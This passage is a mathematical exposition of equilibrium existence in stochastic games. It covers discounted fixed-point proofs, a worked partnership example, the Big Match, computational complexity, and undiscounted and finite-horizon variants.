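The right-hand side of each equation defines a contraction with factor β. If two guesses at W differ by at most d, then the two values of the bracket for each action differ by at most βd, and so do their maxima over actions. Each equation therefore has exactly one solution.

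The solutions also vary continuously with the strategies. Suppose a small change in the others' strategies would alter the right-hand side of the optimality equation by at most δ if W stayed the same. Let D be the largest change in W over all states. The new strategies contribute at most δ to this change and the change in future values contributes at most βD, so D ≤ δ + βD, which gives D ≤ δ/(1 − β). As the change in strategies shrinks to zero, δ does too, and therefore so does D. The same argument works for V. Fink (1964), in *Equilibrium in a Stochastic n-Person Game*, had already used both the contraction and the continuity, and allowed players to have different discount factors.

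*Step 3: Shift probability toward better actions.* Suppose player i takes action a once in state z and then returns to her current strategy. Her discounted total is

Qᵢ(z, a) = r̄ᵢ(z, a) + β · Σ q̄ᵢ(z′ | z, a) · Vᵢ(z′).

Let gainᵢ(z, a) be Qᵢ(z, a) − Vᵢ(z) if this is positive, and 0 otherwise. As in Nash's rule, the map adds these gains to player i's probabilities in each state and rescales the results to sum to 1. The new probabilities depend continuously on the old ones because V does.

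Deng and colleagues use a slightly different map, in which the gain comes from taking action a at every visit to state z instead of only once. The permanent switch repeats the effect of the single switch at each later visit, so one gain is positive exactly when the other is. The two maps therefore leave the same profiles unchanged.

*Step 4: Apply Brouwer's theorem.* A stationary profile is a finite list of probabilities. The set of all such lists is closed and bounded. It is also convex, which means that it contains every weighted average of its members. In the partnership game, the set is a square whose two axes are the partners' probabilities of cooperating. Brouwer's theorem states that a continuous map from such a set to itself leaves at least one point unchanged.

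*Step 5: Show that the unchanged profile is an equilibrium.* Vᵢ(z) is the average of Qᵢ(z, a) over the actions that player i uses, so the argument for Nash's theorem applies within each state. Every gain is therefore 0, so no action is worth more than Vᵢ(z). This means V solves the optimality equation, whose only solution is W, so V = W.

It remains to rule out strategies that use the history. The others respond only to the current state, so whatever has happened before, player i's expected payoff now plus β times the expected V at the next state is at most V at the current state. Applying this inequality n times from the initial state z₁ gives

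E[g₁ + βg₂ + … + βⁿ⁻¹gₙ] + βⁿ · E[Vᵢ(zₙ₊₁)] ≤ Vᵢ(z₁)

for every strategy she could use. As n grows, the second term goes to 0 and the first approaches her discounted total. That total is therefore at most Vᵢ(z₁), which she already gets.

### The stationary equilibria of the partnership game

Always defecting is an equilibrium of the partnership game for every β, since cooperating with a defector does not make the business more likely to survive. Always cooperating, as calculated earlier, is an equilibrium exactly when β is at least 5/14. At β = 0.9, each cooperator's total is 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30, while defecting once and then returning to cooperation yields 4 + 0.9 · 0.4 · 30 = 14.8. Defecting lowers the total only because it may end the business, since the other partner's stationary strategy does not respond to the defection. If a defection ended the business with probability d instead of 0.6,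 cooperation would need β ≥ 1/(1 + 3d). For d = 0.1 that is about 0.77, and for d = 0 no discount factor below 1 is enough.

Above 5/14 there is a third stationary equilibrium, in which both partners cooperate with the same probability p, the positive solution of

1.2βp² + (1 + 0.8β)p = 2 − 0.8β.

| β | Both always cooperate | Both randomize | Both always defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | not an equilibrium | none | 2.17 |
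| 0.5 | 6 | 4.60 (p = 0.84) | 2.5 |
| 0.9 | 30 | 4.85 (p = 0.55) | 3.125 |
| 0.99 | 300 | 4.98 (p = 0.51) | 3.31 |

The entries are each partner's discounted total. At β = 0.9, cooperators get almost ten times as much as defectors, but the theorem does not determine which equilibrium the partners will play.

The map from step 3 does not settle the matter either. At β = 0.9, if both partners start by cooperating with probability 0.6, the map raises that probability to about 0.645, and applying it repeatedly moves them toward permanent cooperation. If they start at 0.5, the map lowers the probability to about 0.435, and they end up close to permanent defection. The randomized equilibrium is also a fixed point, but if both partners change p by the same amount, however small, the map moves them further away from it.

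Equilibria that the theorem doesn't cover can also be better than those it does. Suppose both partners cooperate until someone defects, then both defect for as long as the business lasts. A defector now expects 4 + 0.8β/(1 − 0.4β) in total, so cooperation is worth more whenever β is above about 0.297. When β is between that value and 5/14, the threat of defection sustains permanent cooperation, while the only stationary equilibrium is permanent defection.

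### Where the proof needs β below 1

Brouwer's theorem and the argument that all gains are 0 have nothing to do with discounting. The proof uses β < 1 in four other places:

- *The value of a profile.* In matrix form, the equation for V is V = r + βPV, where r lists the expected stage payoffs and P the transition probabilities under x. Rogers and the MIT notes solve it as V = (I − βP)⁻¹r, where I is the identity matrix. The inverse always exists for β < 1. It never exists for β = 1, because each row of P adds up to 1.
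- *The optimality equation.* The contraction factor is β, so β < 1 ensures that the equation has a single solution.
- *Continuity.* The bound δ/(1 − β) is finite only for β < 1. For their map, Deng and colleagues show that a change of δ in the probabilities changes the map's output by at most 9nS²A²Rδ/(1 − β)², where n is the number of players, S the number of states, A the largest number of actions and R the largest stage payoff.
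- *The distant future.* In step 5, βⁿ · E[Vᵢ(zₙ₊₁)] must go to 0, so that a player cannot profit from promising payoffs that never arrive.

Even though payoffs are continuous in the partners' strategies, a small change in strategy can change them a lot when β is close to 1. If both partners cooperate with probability 0.99 instead of 1, the normalized payoff falls from 3 to 2.69 for β = 0.9, but from 3 to 0.23 for β = 0.999. Very patient partners expect the business to last a long time, so even rare defections will probably end it while most of its value is still to come.

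### Kakutani's theorem and the question of credit

The most direct way to look for an equilibrium is to replace each player's strategy by a best reply to the others, but best replies need not vary continuously. In the partnership game with β = 0.9, a partner's best reply is to defect if the other cooperates with probability below about 0.55 and to cooperate if it is above. At the threshold, every strategy is a best reply. Nash's rule avoids this jump by moving probability gradually.

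Kakutani's theorem allows for the jump because it applies to maps that assign a set of points to each point. It guarantees that some point belongs to its own set. The sets of best replies must be nonempty and convex, and limits of best replies must be best replies. Convexity follows from the optimality equation. Given W, a stationary strategy is a best reply exactly if it uses only actions that attain the maximum in each state, so any mixture of two best replies is also a best reply. Rogers proves the stronger result that the best replies form a polyhedron whose corners are strategies without randomization. He writes the proof for two players and discusses the extension to any number.

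Fink had published a proof using Kakutani's theorem for any number of players in 1964, with competing firms as his motivating example. His proof also covers games that restrict each player to a closed convex set of mixed actions. The next article in the same volume was Takahashi's *Equilibrium Points of Stochastic Non-Cooperative n-Person Games* (1964). Takahashi allowed infinite, compact action sets with continuous payoffs and transition probabilities, and assumed a positive chance of stopping at every stage instead of discounting. With infinite action sets, the mixed actions form an infinite-dimensional space, so Takahashi used a generalization of Kakutani's theorem due to Ky Fan and Irving Glicksberg. Takahashi cites Fink and describes the two arguments as closely related, though later writers often call the proofs independent.

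Sobel learned of Rogers's work shortly after finishing his own paper. He says that their results are nearly the same, though one of his theorems is slightly stronger, and that his arguments are somewhat simpler because he used Brouwer's theorem.

In 1973, Parthasarathy's *Discounted, Positive, and Noncooperative Stochastic Games* named Rogers and Sobel as the first to consider noncooperative stochastic games, overlooking Fink's and Takahashi's 1964 papers. More recent work usually credits Fink and Takahashi, as Sorin does, and as Hansen and Nie (2025) do in *On the Complexity of Stationary Nash Equilibria*. Deng and colleagues present their Brouwer proof as an alternative to Fink's without citing Sobel's. Textbooks still use the older approach, and Solan (2022) derives the theorem from Kakutani's in *Kakutani’s Fixed-Point Theorem and Multiplayer Discounted Stochastic Games*. Judging by the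 dates, Fink and Takahashi proved the discounted existence theorem first, and Sobel contributed the simpler proof.

### Infinitely many states

The theorem still holds if there are countably infinitely many states and the stage payoffs are bounded. To prove this, Sorin numbers the states, keeps the first n and replaces the others with an absorbing state with payoff 0. Each such finite game has a stationary equilibrium. As n grows, some sequence of these equilibria converges in every state, and the limit is an equilibrium of the original game.

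With a continuum of states, a stationary equilibrium may not exist even if the action sets are finite. Mertens and Parthasarathy's theorem still provides a subgame-perfect equilibrium, but its strategies depend on both the current state and the payoff each player expects from the rest of the game. These expected payoffs can depend on earlier actions, so the players may behave differently when they return to the same state.

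This dependence on the past is sometimes unavoidable. Levy (2013), in *Discounted Stochastic Games with No Stationary Nash Equilibrium*, constructs two games with finitely many players and actions and a continuum of states. In the first, only one player moves at a time and each action determines the next state with certainty. This game has no equilibrium in Markov strategies and no stationary approximate equilibrium. So in the equilibrium that Mertens and Parthasarathy's theorem provides for it, the players' strategies must depend on more than the current state and date.

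Levy's second example has random transitions that satisfy stronger regularity conditions, so deterministic transitions alone cannot explain the failure. The published version contained a serious error, which Levy and Andrew McLennan corrected in 2015.

The obstacle is a lack of convexity. A one-shot game may have equilibrium payoffs of (1, 3) and (3, 1) but not (2, 2). With a continuum of states, strategies can alternate ever more finely between the first two, and the limit of those strategies may require (2, 2). Enough randomness in the transitions removes the problem. He and Sun's *Stationary Markov Perfect Equilibria in Discounted Stochastic Games* (2013) assumes, roughly, that the players' actions influence only part of the next state and chance determines the rest, which can then serve as a lottery between equilibria. Page's *On K-Class Discounted Stochastic Games* (2016) derives stationary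 equilibria from a more general condition, which covers He and Sun's and also the "noisy" games that John Duggan introduced in 2012. This condition excludes one-shot games whose equilibria form a closed loop, the feature behind Levy's counterexamples.

### The difficulty of finding a stationary equilibrium

Brouwer's theorem gives no efficient way to find the fixed point. A one-shot game is a stochastic game with one state, so finding a stationary equilibrium of a stochastic game is at least as hard as solving a one-shot game. Deng and colleagues, and separately Jin, Muthukumar and Sidford (2022) in *The Complexity of Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Stochastic Games*, proved that finding an approximate stationary equilibrium is no harder, in the sense that both problems belong to PPAD.

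This was not obvious, because the number of a player's pure stationary strategies grows exponentially with the number of states. Deng and colleagues avoid listing them by searching for an approximate fixed point of their map on a grid of probabilities. They also prove that if a player can gain at most ε by changing her behavior in any single state, she can gain at most ε/(1 − β) by changing it everywhere. It is therefore enough to check one state at a time, though the checks must be more precise as β approaches 1.

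Exact equilibria are harder to compute. In *FIXP-membership via Convex Optimization* (2021), Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues place the problem in FIXP, the class that already describes the difficulty of computing exact equilibria in one-shot games with three or more players.

Turn-based games, in which only one player moves in each state, show that much of the difficulty comes from requiring stationary strategies. They are easy to solve when the last stage is known, because backward induction only requires choosing the mover's best action in each state. The infinite discounted versions are almost as easy if strategies may depend on the stage. Suppose β = 1/2 and stage payoffs lie between 0 and 1. Less than a thousandth of the normalized payoff remains after ten stages, so the players can solve the first ten stages by backward induction and do anything afterward, and nobody can gain more than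 0.001 by deviating.

Yet *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* shows that finding a stationary approximate equilibrium of these games is PPAD-hard if the permitted error is small enough, even for two players and β = 1/2. Hansen and Nie give a simpler proof that covers every error below about 0.0006. Because these games have no last stage, the best action in one state can depend on the action chosen in another, and vice versa. In an example by Zinkevich and colleagues, two players each control one state, with two actions there, and the only stationary equilibrium requires randomization.

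Hansen and Nie also prove that an exact stationary equilibrium of a two-player turn-based game is no harder to find than an approximate one, since both problems are PPAD-complete. Such a game always has an equilibrium with rational probabilities if its data are rational. They construct three-player games with rational data whose only stationary equilibrium has irrational probabilities. With four players, finding an exact equilibrium is at least as hard as comparing a sum of square roots with a given number, a problem for which researchers have long sought a polynomial-time method. Jin and colleagues identify restrictions on the payoffs under which turn-based games can be solved in polynomial time.

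Weakening the solution concept does not make stationary equilibria easy to compute. In a *coarse correlated equilibrium*, a mediator draws a joint action at random, and no player gains by deciding in advance to ignore the mediator's recommendations. Linear programming finds one efficiently in a one-shot game. But Farina, Kontogiannis and colleagues prove in *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* (2026) that finding an approximate stationary one in a two-player discounted game is PPAD-complete, even if only one player's actions affect the transitions and each player has two actions. Their result holds for any fixed β in [1/16, 1) if the equilibrium conditions must hold in every state.

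In these single-controller games, the difficulty disappears if the players share a random draw before play begins. The draw selects a stationary strategy for every player, and learning algorithms can efficiently find a suitable distribution for it. A mediator who must make a new draw at each visit to a state, based only on that state, cannot coordinate the players' behavior across states and dates.

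## Where does the proof break when payoffs are not discounted?

The fixed-point proof for discounted games requires that small changes in strategies cause only small changes in payoffs. Long-run average payoffs can jump after a small change, even in the partnership game. That game still has equilibria, such as permanent cooperation, but the proof no longer establishes that they exist. Some other games have no exact equilibrium.

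### Payoffs that jump

Suppose each partner defects with probability x at every stage. While the business runs, each partner earns 3 − 2x + x² per stage on average, and the business ends at each stage with probability 0.6x(2 − x), or about 1.2x if x is small. If x = 0, the business never ends and each partner's long-run average is 3. For any positive x, it eventually ends and the long-run average is 0, even though with x = 0.01 the business lasts 84 stages on average and earns each partner about 250 in total.

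The normalized discounted payoff is

(1 − β)(3 − 2x + x²) / (1 − β + 0.6βx(2 − x)).

For any fixed β below 1, the denominator is never 0, so this payoff is continuous in x. Continuity can fail in the limit as β approaches 1.

| Probability of defecting, x | β = 0.9 | β = 0.99 | β = 0.999 | β = 0.9999 | Long-run average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.0001 | 3.00 | 2.96 | 2.68 | 1.36 | 0 |
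| 0.001 | 2.97 | 2.68 | 1.36 | 0.23 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 2.69 | 1.37 | 0.23 | 0.02 | 0 |

When x and 1 − β are both small, the payoff is close to 3/(1 + 1.2x/(1 − β)), which depends only on the ratio of x to 1 − β. If the two are equal, the payoff is about 1.36. The payoff tends to 3 if x shrinks much faster than 1 − β, and to 0 if x shrinks much more slowly.

The set of best replies is discontinuous too. If one partner defects with the same probability x > 0 at every stage, the business will eventually end whatever the other does. Every strategy of the other partner then averages 0, so every strategy is a best reply, including permanent defection. But permanent defection is not a best reply to permanent cooperation, because it averages 0 and cooperating averages 3. It is therefore a best reply when x = 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on, but not at the limit x = 0. Kakutani's theorem does not apply, because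 it requires a limit of best replies to be a best reply to the limit strategy. The proof from Brouwer's theorem also fails, because the map it uses is continuous only if payoffs are.

A player who faces stationary opponents still has a best reply. Her problem is a Markov decision process, and *Optimality in different strategy classes in zero-sum stochastic games* notes that such a problem always has a stationary optimal strategy if the number of states is finite. The difficulty is finding strategies that are best replies to one another.

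### An optimality equation with too many solutions, or none

In the discounted proof, the optimality equation determines the most a player can get. Consider a partner who faces a permanent cooperator, and let w be the value to her of a running business. If w is her undiscounted total, the equation becomes

w = max(3 + w, 4 + 0.4w),

which no finite number satisfies. If w is her long-run average, today's payoff has no weight, and the equation becomes

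w = max(w, 0.4w).

Every w from 0 upward satisfies this one, so it does not single out the correct answer, 3.

If Shapley's map were a contraction, it would have exactly one fixed point. Renault (2019), in *A tutorial on Zero-sum Stochastic Games*, notes that without discounting the map is only *non-expansive*. It never moves two guesses further apart, but it need not bring them closer together. For example, adding 1 to the guess in every state adds 1 to every result, so the two results are as far apart as the two guesses were.

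Checking one action at a time does not establish whether a strategy is optimal either. Suppose a single player chooses between payoffs of 1 and 0 at every stage, and always takes 0. Her strategy passes the check because taking 1 once would not change her long-run average, but taking 1 forever would raise that average to 1.

### The Big Match

In Everett's coin game, Player 2 can come within ε of the best result with a simple stationary strategy. Gillette introduced a harder game in 1957, and David Blackwell and Thomas Ferguson solved it in 1968 under the name "the Big Match".

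At each stage of a zero-sum game, Player 2 chooses 0 or 1 and Player 1 tries to predict her choice. He gets 1 if he is right and 0 if he is wrong. Play continues as long as he predicts 0. The first time he predicts 1, the game effectively ends, and his payoff at that stage repeats forever.

| | Player 2 chooses 1 | Player 2 chooses 0 |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 stops (predicts 1)** | 1 forever | 0 forever |
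| **Player 1 continues (predicts 0)** | 1 stage at 0; they play on | 1 stage at 1; they play on |

Player 2 can hold Player 1 to 1/2 by tossing a fair coin at every stage, since Player 1 is then right half the time whatever he does. If the last stage is known, Player 1 can guarantee himself 1/2 with the strategy given in *The Big Match with a clock and a bit of memory*, which stops with probability 1/(k + 1) when k stages are left. In the discounted game, he can guarantee 1/2 by stopping at every stage with probability (1 − β)/(2 − β). These probabilities approach 0 as the horizon grows or β approaches 1, respectively. In the limit, Player 1 never stops, and Player 2 can hold him to 0 by choosing 1 forever.

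The infinite-horizon game has no equilibrium in stationary strategies. If Player 1 stops with positive probability at every stage, Player 2's best reply is to choose 0 every time, so that he stops at the wrong time. But if she always chooses 0, he should never stop. If he never stops, she should always choose 1, and then he should stop. Rogers presents Gillette's example with the players' roles exchanged and also traces the failure to an abrupt change in one player's best reply when the other's probability of stopping reaches 0.

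### Why Player 1 has no optimal strategy

Player 1 cannot guarantee himself exactly 1/2 with more complicated strategies either. Suppose he had a strategy that did, and that it made him stop at the first stage with probability p > 0. Player 2 could choose 0 at that stage and toss a fair coin from then on. Player 1 would then get 0 with probability p and expect 1/2 otherwise, which is less than 1/2 overall. So p must be 0.

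One stage has no effect on the long-run average, so Player 1's strategy must also guarantee 1/2 from the second stage onward, whatever Player 2 chose at the first. By the same argument, he cannot stop at the second stage or any later one. But then he never stops, and Player 2 can keep his average payoff at 0.

Flesch, Thuijsman and Vrieze (1998) prove a more general result about zero-sum games with long-run average payoffs. If a player has an optimal strategy, he also has a stationary strategy within ε of optimal, for every ε > 0. In the Big Match, Player 1's stationary strategies all guarantee only 0, so the result also implies that he has no optimal strategy.

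### Why the clock is not enough

A Markov strategy lets Player 1 vary his probability of stopping from stage to stage, but he must ignore what Player 2 has chosen. Such a strategy also guarantees him nothing. For any ε > 0, there is a stage N after which he stops with a total probability of less than ε. Player 2 can choose 0 up to stage N and 1 forever after. If Player 1 stops by stage N, he is wrong and gets 0. If he never stops, his long-run average is also 0. He gets 1 only if he stops after stage N, which happens with probability less than ε.

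For example, suppose Player 1 stops at stage t with probability 1/(t + 1)² if he has not stopped already. The probability that he ever stops is 1/2, but the probability that he stops after stage 100 is less than 0.005. If Player 2 chooses 0 for 100 stages and then switches to 1, Player 1's expected payoff is less than 0.005.

Thuijsman and Vrieze's *The Bad Match; A Total Reward Stochastic Game* (1987) uses a similar two-part reply in a game whose long-run average is always worth 0. The paper instead compares the running totals of payoffs, averaged over time. The game's value under this criterion is also 0, but Player 1 cannot guarantee more than −1 with a strategy that ignores history. So players can need history under this criterion as well as under long-run averages.

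### A strategy that responds to history

Blackwell and Ferguson made the probability that Player 1 stops depend on Player 2's past choices. In Renault's version, Player 1 keeps a counter that starts at a whole number M. He adds 1 whenever she chooses 0 and subtracts 1 whenever she chooses 1. When the counter is at c, he stops with probability 1/(c + 1)².

If she mostly chooses 0, he is already collecting good payoffs, the counter is high and he rarely stops. If she mostly chooses 1, his payoffs are low, but the counter falls and he becomes more likely to stop, probably at a moment when stopping pays. At 0 he stops for certain. For every T, and whatever she does, his expected average over the first T stages is at least

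M/(2(M + 1)) − M/(2T).

For long games, this comes to about 0.45 with M = 9 and 0.495 with M = 99.

To prove it, give Player 1 a score of 1/2 while they are still playing, 1 if he has stopped correctly and 0 if he has stopped wrongly. Write f(c) = c/(2(c + 1)) and let s = 1/(c + 1)² be his probability of stopping. A little algebra shows that, for c ≥ 1,

- if she chooses 1, then s · 1 + (1 − s) · f(c − 1) = f(c);
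- if she chooses 0, then s · 0 + (1 − s) · f(c + 1) = f(c).

So if his expected score from the next counter value is at least f of that value, his expected score from the current value c is at least f(c), whichever number she chooses. At c = 0 he stops at once, and his score cannot be below f(0) = 0. With no stages left, his score is 1/2, which is more than f(c) for every c. Working backward, his expected score is at least f(M) = M/(2(M + 1)) after any number of stages.

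Player 1's actual payoffs can fall slightly short of the score. The counter never drops below 0 before play stops, so Player 2 can have chosen 1 at most M more times than 0. Player 1's total up to that point is therefore at most M/2 below half the number of stages, which lowers his average over T stages by at most M/(2T).

The trick that defeated the Markov strategy no longer works. Suppose M = 9 and Player 2 chooses 0 for 100 stages, then 1 forever. Player 1 has about a 9 percent chance of stopping wrongly during the first 100 stages. If he does not stop then, the counter starts to fall, and he will certainly stop while she is choosing 1. His expected long-run average payoff is therefore about 0.91.

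As long as Player 1 has not stopped, the remaining game is the same after every history. If the horizon is known, he can safely ignore what has already happened. In the endless game, however, he needs one strategy that does well against every plan Player 2 might have, so he uses the counter to balance the payoffs he has collected against the risk of stopping wrongly.

### How much history he must remember

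The counter can take more and more values as the game goes on, but Player 1 needs less memory than that. *The Big Match with a clock and a bit of memory* proves that for every ε > 0, he can get within ε of the value if he knows the stage number and has two memory states. He updates the memory at random and hides it from Player 2. If his strategy cannot use the stage number, no finite number of memory states is enough.

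Secrecy also matters. *Stochastic Games with Limited Public Memory* (Hansen, Ibsen-Jensen and Neyman, 2025) shows that if Player 2 can see Player 1's memory state, any finite memory is worthless in the Big Match, even with a clock. But in every finite zero-sum stochastic game, each player has near-optimal strategies with public memory in which the number of memory states used in the first n stages grows no faster than a multiple of log n.

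### Why the general question is about ε-equilibria

In the Big Match, suppose Player 1 uses the counter and Player 2 tosses a fair coin. Player 1 cannot gain by deviating, because the coin gives him 1/2 whatever he does. If Player 2 deviates, she can lower his long-run average by at most 1/(2(M + 1)), so with M = 49 the two strategies form a 0.01-equilibrium. A large enough M makes the approximation as close as desired.

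As in Everett's game, no exact equilibrium exists. An exact equilibrium would have to give Player 1 exactly 1/2, but no strategy guarantees him that much, so Player 2 could gain by deviating.

Markov strategies are not sufficient even for an ε-equilibrium when ε is small. Suppose Player 1 uses a Markov strategy in an ε-equilibrium. His payoff must be at least 1/2 − ε, since otherwise he could gain more than ε by switching to the counter with a large M. It must also be at most ε, since Player 2 can bring it arbitrarily close to 0. Both bounds can hold only if ε is at least 1/4.

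A general existence theorem for infinite-horizon undiscounted games can therefore establish at most ε-equilibria in history-dependent strategies. Mertens and Neyman (1982) prove that these exist for zero-sum games in *Stochastic games have a value*.

### When the fixed-point argument still works

In the partnership game, the average payoff jumps because even a tiny probability of defecting changes where play ends up. This cannot happen in an irreducible game. In the simplest kind of irreducible game, play can reach every state from every other under every stationary profile, so no mistake has permanent consequences.

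Suppose that a dissolved business reopens with probability 0.1 at each stage, and that bad luck closes a running business with probability 0.05 even if both partners cooperate. A defection still closes it with probability 0.6. If d is the overall probability that a running business closes at a given stage, the business runs for a fraction 0.1/(0.1 + d) of the time in the long run. Permanent cooperation now gives an average payoff of 2 instead of 3. If each partner defects with probability 0.001, the average is 1.98, and with probability 0.01, it is 1.85. The payoff moves smoothly toward 2 as the defection probability x goes to 0.

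This game has three stationary equilibria. The partners can always cooperate and average 2, always defect and average 0.29, or cooperate with probability about 0.58 and average 0.45.

For irreducible games in general, Rogers replaces discounted values with long-run frequencies. Under a stationary profile x, let P(x) be the matrix of transition probabilities between states. The fractions of time that play spends in the states form a list π(x), which is the only solution of

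π(x) = π(x)P(x), with entries that add up to 1.

The solution is a ratio of polynomials in the players' probabilities, and its denominator is never 0, so π(x) varies continuously with x. Player i's long-run average payoff is the sum over states of πz(x) · rᵢ(z, x), where rᵢ(z, x) is her expected stage payoff in state z. This average is therefore also continuous, and it is the same from every initial state. Rogers shows that the best replies form a convex set, as in the discounted case, and Kakutani's theorem then gives a stationary equilibrium. Sobel again uses Brouwer's theorem. Gillette, and later Hoffman and Karp, had already solved the zero-sum case.

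The optimality equation also has a workable replacement. With the other players' strategies fixed, it is

g + h(z) = maxₐ [r̄ᵢ(z, a) + Σ q̄ᵢ(z′ | z, a) · h(z′)],

where r̄ᵢ and q̄ᵢ are, as before, player i's expected stage payoffs and the transition probabilities she faces. The number g is the best long-run average she can get, and h(z) measures how much better or worse it is to start in state z than elsewhere. The equation determines g uniquely, and it determines h up to an added constant.

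Rogers also proves existence under a weaker condition, which lets play leave some states for good but requires that it can settle in only one group of states. The example above still meets this condition if bad luck never closes the business, even though permanent cooperators then never return to the dissolved state. The original partnership game does not meet it, because two permanent cooperators stay forever in whichever state they start in, whether in business or dissolved. The Big Match does not meet it either, because it has two absorbing states, one good for Player 1 and one bad.

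Under the weaker condition, payoffs are still continuous, but the set of best replies may not be convex. Suppose a player gets 1 in state A whether she stays there or moves to state B. In B, she gets either 1 or 0, depending on her action, and then returns to A. She averages 1 if she always stays in A, even if her strategy would choose the action that gives 0 in B. She also averages 1 if she always moves to B and chooses the action that gives 1 there. But if she mixes the two strategies equally in each state, she sometimes gets 0 in B, so her average falls to 5/6. Rogers keeps only those best replies that satisfy the optimality equation in every state, including states that play never revisits. This smaller set is convex, so Kakutani's theorem applies again.

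With infinitely many states, play may take ever longer to settle, so existence proofs need a stronger condition. Nowak and Szajowski's survey *Non-Zero-Sum Stochastic Games* (1998) describes how Federgruen extended Rogers's and Sobel's work to countably many states by assuming *uniform geometric ergodicity*. Under this condition, the effect of the initial state on the probabilities of later states is at most γαⁿ after n stages, with the same γ and α < 1 for every stationary profile. For uncountable state spaces, Nowak obtained stationary equilibria under this condition and some continuity assumptions, but the players must also observe a common random signal at each stage. He did not need the signal in special classes of games, such as those in which both payoffs and transition probabilities are sums of separate contributions from each player.

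Work on learning algorithms for average payoffs uses similar conditions. *A Payoff-Based Policy Gradient Method in Stochastic Games with Long-Run Average Payoffs* (2024) assumes a common upper bound, across all stationary profiles, on the time it takes for the effect of the initial state to fade. Its definition of equilibrium considers only deviations to stationary strategies, which is enough in a finite game.

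## When does a bound on the ending time make the game finite?

Payoffs vary continuously in irreducible games because play can't get trapped in some of the states. They also vary continuously if play is certain to end even when all the players work together to prolong it. A long enough finite game then approximates the infinite-horizon game. The partnership game doesn't meet this condition, because the partners can prolong it forever by cooperating.

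Different rules for closing the business lead to different kinds of ending:

| How the business closes | Kind of ending | Greatest possible chance of lasting more than t stages |
|---|---|---|
| The partnership contract expires after stage 10 | Hard cap | 0 once t reaches 10 |
| An outside event closes it with probability 0.1 after each stage, in addition to the risk from defections | Fixed chance at every stage | 0.9^t |
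| It closes after three bad stages in a row, and a stage may be bad even if both partners cooperate | Certain, but with no cap and no fixed chance | Positive for every t, but tends to 0 |
| It closes only if someone defects, as in the original game | Avoidable | 1 |

If play is certain to end and all later payoffs are 0, every long-run average payoff is 0, so it is natural to compare total undiscounted payoffs up to the end instead.

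### A hard cap

If play must stop by stage T whatever the players do, one can add the stage number to the state. The same state at stages 3 and 4 then counts as two different states, so play never visits a state twice. If the original game has n states, the enlarged game has at most nT, and backward induction solves it. A Markov strategy in the original game is a stationary strategy in the enlarged one.

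A game can have a bound on its ending time even if its rules don't include one. Whether it does depends on the graph of the n states in which play is still going on, with an arrow from one state to another whenever some joint action makes that move possible. If the arrows form no loop, play ends within n stages, because a longer play would have to visit some state twice. If there is a loop, no bound exists, because the players can keep choosing the actions that lead around it and have a positive chance of completing any number of rounds.

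In a loop-free game, it is easy to find an equilibrium but hard to find one that gives the players particular payoffs. Hansen and Sølvsten (2020), in *∃R-Completeness of Stationary Nash Equilibria in Perfect Information Stochastic Games*, study the problem of deciding whether such a game has a stationary equilibrium that guarantees each player a given payoff. They prove that this problem is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. This holds even if only one player moves in each state and chance plays no part.

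### A chance of ending at every stage

Suppose play stops with probability s after each stage, whatever the players do. Play then reaches stage t with probability (1 − s)^(t−1), so the expected total payoff is the discounted total for β = 1 − s. If an outside event closes the partnership with probability 0.1 after each stage, the partnership has the stationary equilibria calculated earlier for β = 0.9.

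In Shapley's model, the chance of stopping may depend on the state and the players' actions, as long as it is always positive. Vrieze (1987) shows in *Stochastic games with finite state and action spaces* that such a game is equivalent to a discounted game whose discount rate depends on the state and the actions. In the partnership with outside closures, the future has a weight of 0.9 after mutual cooperation and 0.9 · 0.4 = 0.36 after a defection. The contraction proof still works because the largest of these weights is below 1.

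A finite game approximates this kind of game well if it is long enough. If no stage payoff exceeds M in absolute value and s is the smallest chance of stopping, the payoffs after stage t are worth at most

(1 − s)^t · M/s

in expectation, according to *Shapley’s Stochastic Games*. In the partnership, M = 4. With s = 0.1, this bound is about 14 after 10 stages, but only 0.001 after 100. With s = 0.001, it takes about 15,200 stages to fall to 0.001.

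### A certain end without a fixed chance

Now suppose the business closes after three bad stages in a row. A stage is bad with probability 1/2 if both partners cooperate and with probability 1 if either defects. The stage payoffs are the same as before.

The business cannot close for at least three stages after a good stage, so its chance of closing is zero at some stages. There is also no cap on how long it can last, because good stages may keep coming. Yet even two partners who always cooperate will eventually have three bad stages in a row.

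The following argument shows that in any finite game with a certain end, the chance of lasting longer than t stages shrinks at least geometrically. Let n be the number of states in which play is still going on, and let p be the smallest positive transition probability. Rank the states as follows:

1. Give rank 0 to the states in which play has ended.
2. Give rank 1 to every state in which each joint action has a positive chance of ending play immediately.
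3. Then, for k = 2, 3 and so on, give rank k to every remaining state in which each joint action has a positive chance of leading to a state of lower rank.

Suppose this procedure stopped before ranking every state. Each unranked state would then have a joint action that leads with certainty to an unranked state, possibly itself. By always choosing these actions, the players could keep play going forever, which contradicts the assumption that play must end. So every state receives a rank, and no rank is higher than n.

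At each stage, the rank falls with probability at least p, whatever the players do and however they randomize. If it falls at every stage, play ends within n stages. Play therefore ends within the next n stages with probability at least

η = pⁿ,

and this remains true after any history. The chance that play lasts more than Kn stages is at most (1 − η)^K.

The three-bad-stages game has n = 3 and p = 1/2. The business has rank 3 after a good stage, rank 2 after one bad stage and rank 1 after two. So η = 1/8, and the chance of surviving past 150 stages is at most (7/8)^50, which is below 0.13 percent. The true chance is about four in a million if both partners always cooperate. The bound is much larger because it leaves out runs of bad stages that begin in one block of three stages and end in the next.

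Play can still last a very long time. If the business closed only after ten bad stages in a row, it would last 2,046 stages on average under permanent cooperation.

### From a truncated game to an approximate equilibrium

If stage payoffs are at most M in absolute value, stages Kn + 1 to (K + 1)n contribute at most nM(1 − η)^K to a player's expected total. The next n stages contribute at most nM(1 − η)^(K+1), and so on. Everything after stage Kn is therefore worth at most

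B = nM(1 − η)^K / η.

Now end the game artificially after stage Kn and find an equilibrium of this finite game by backward induction. In the full game, let the players follow these strategies up to stage Kn and do anything afterward. If one player deviates, then

her full payoff from deviating
≤ her payoff from deviating in the truncated game + B
≤ her equilibrium payoff in the truncated game + B
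≤ her full payoff from not deviating + 2B.

So the strategies form an ε-equilibrium of the full game with ε = 2B. For the three-bad-stages game with M = 4, truncating after 150 stages gives an ε of about 0.24, and truncating after 222 stages gives an ε below 0.01.

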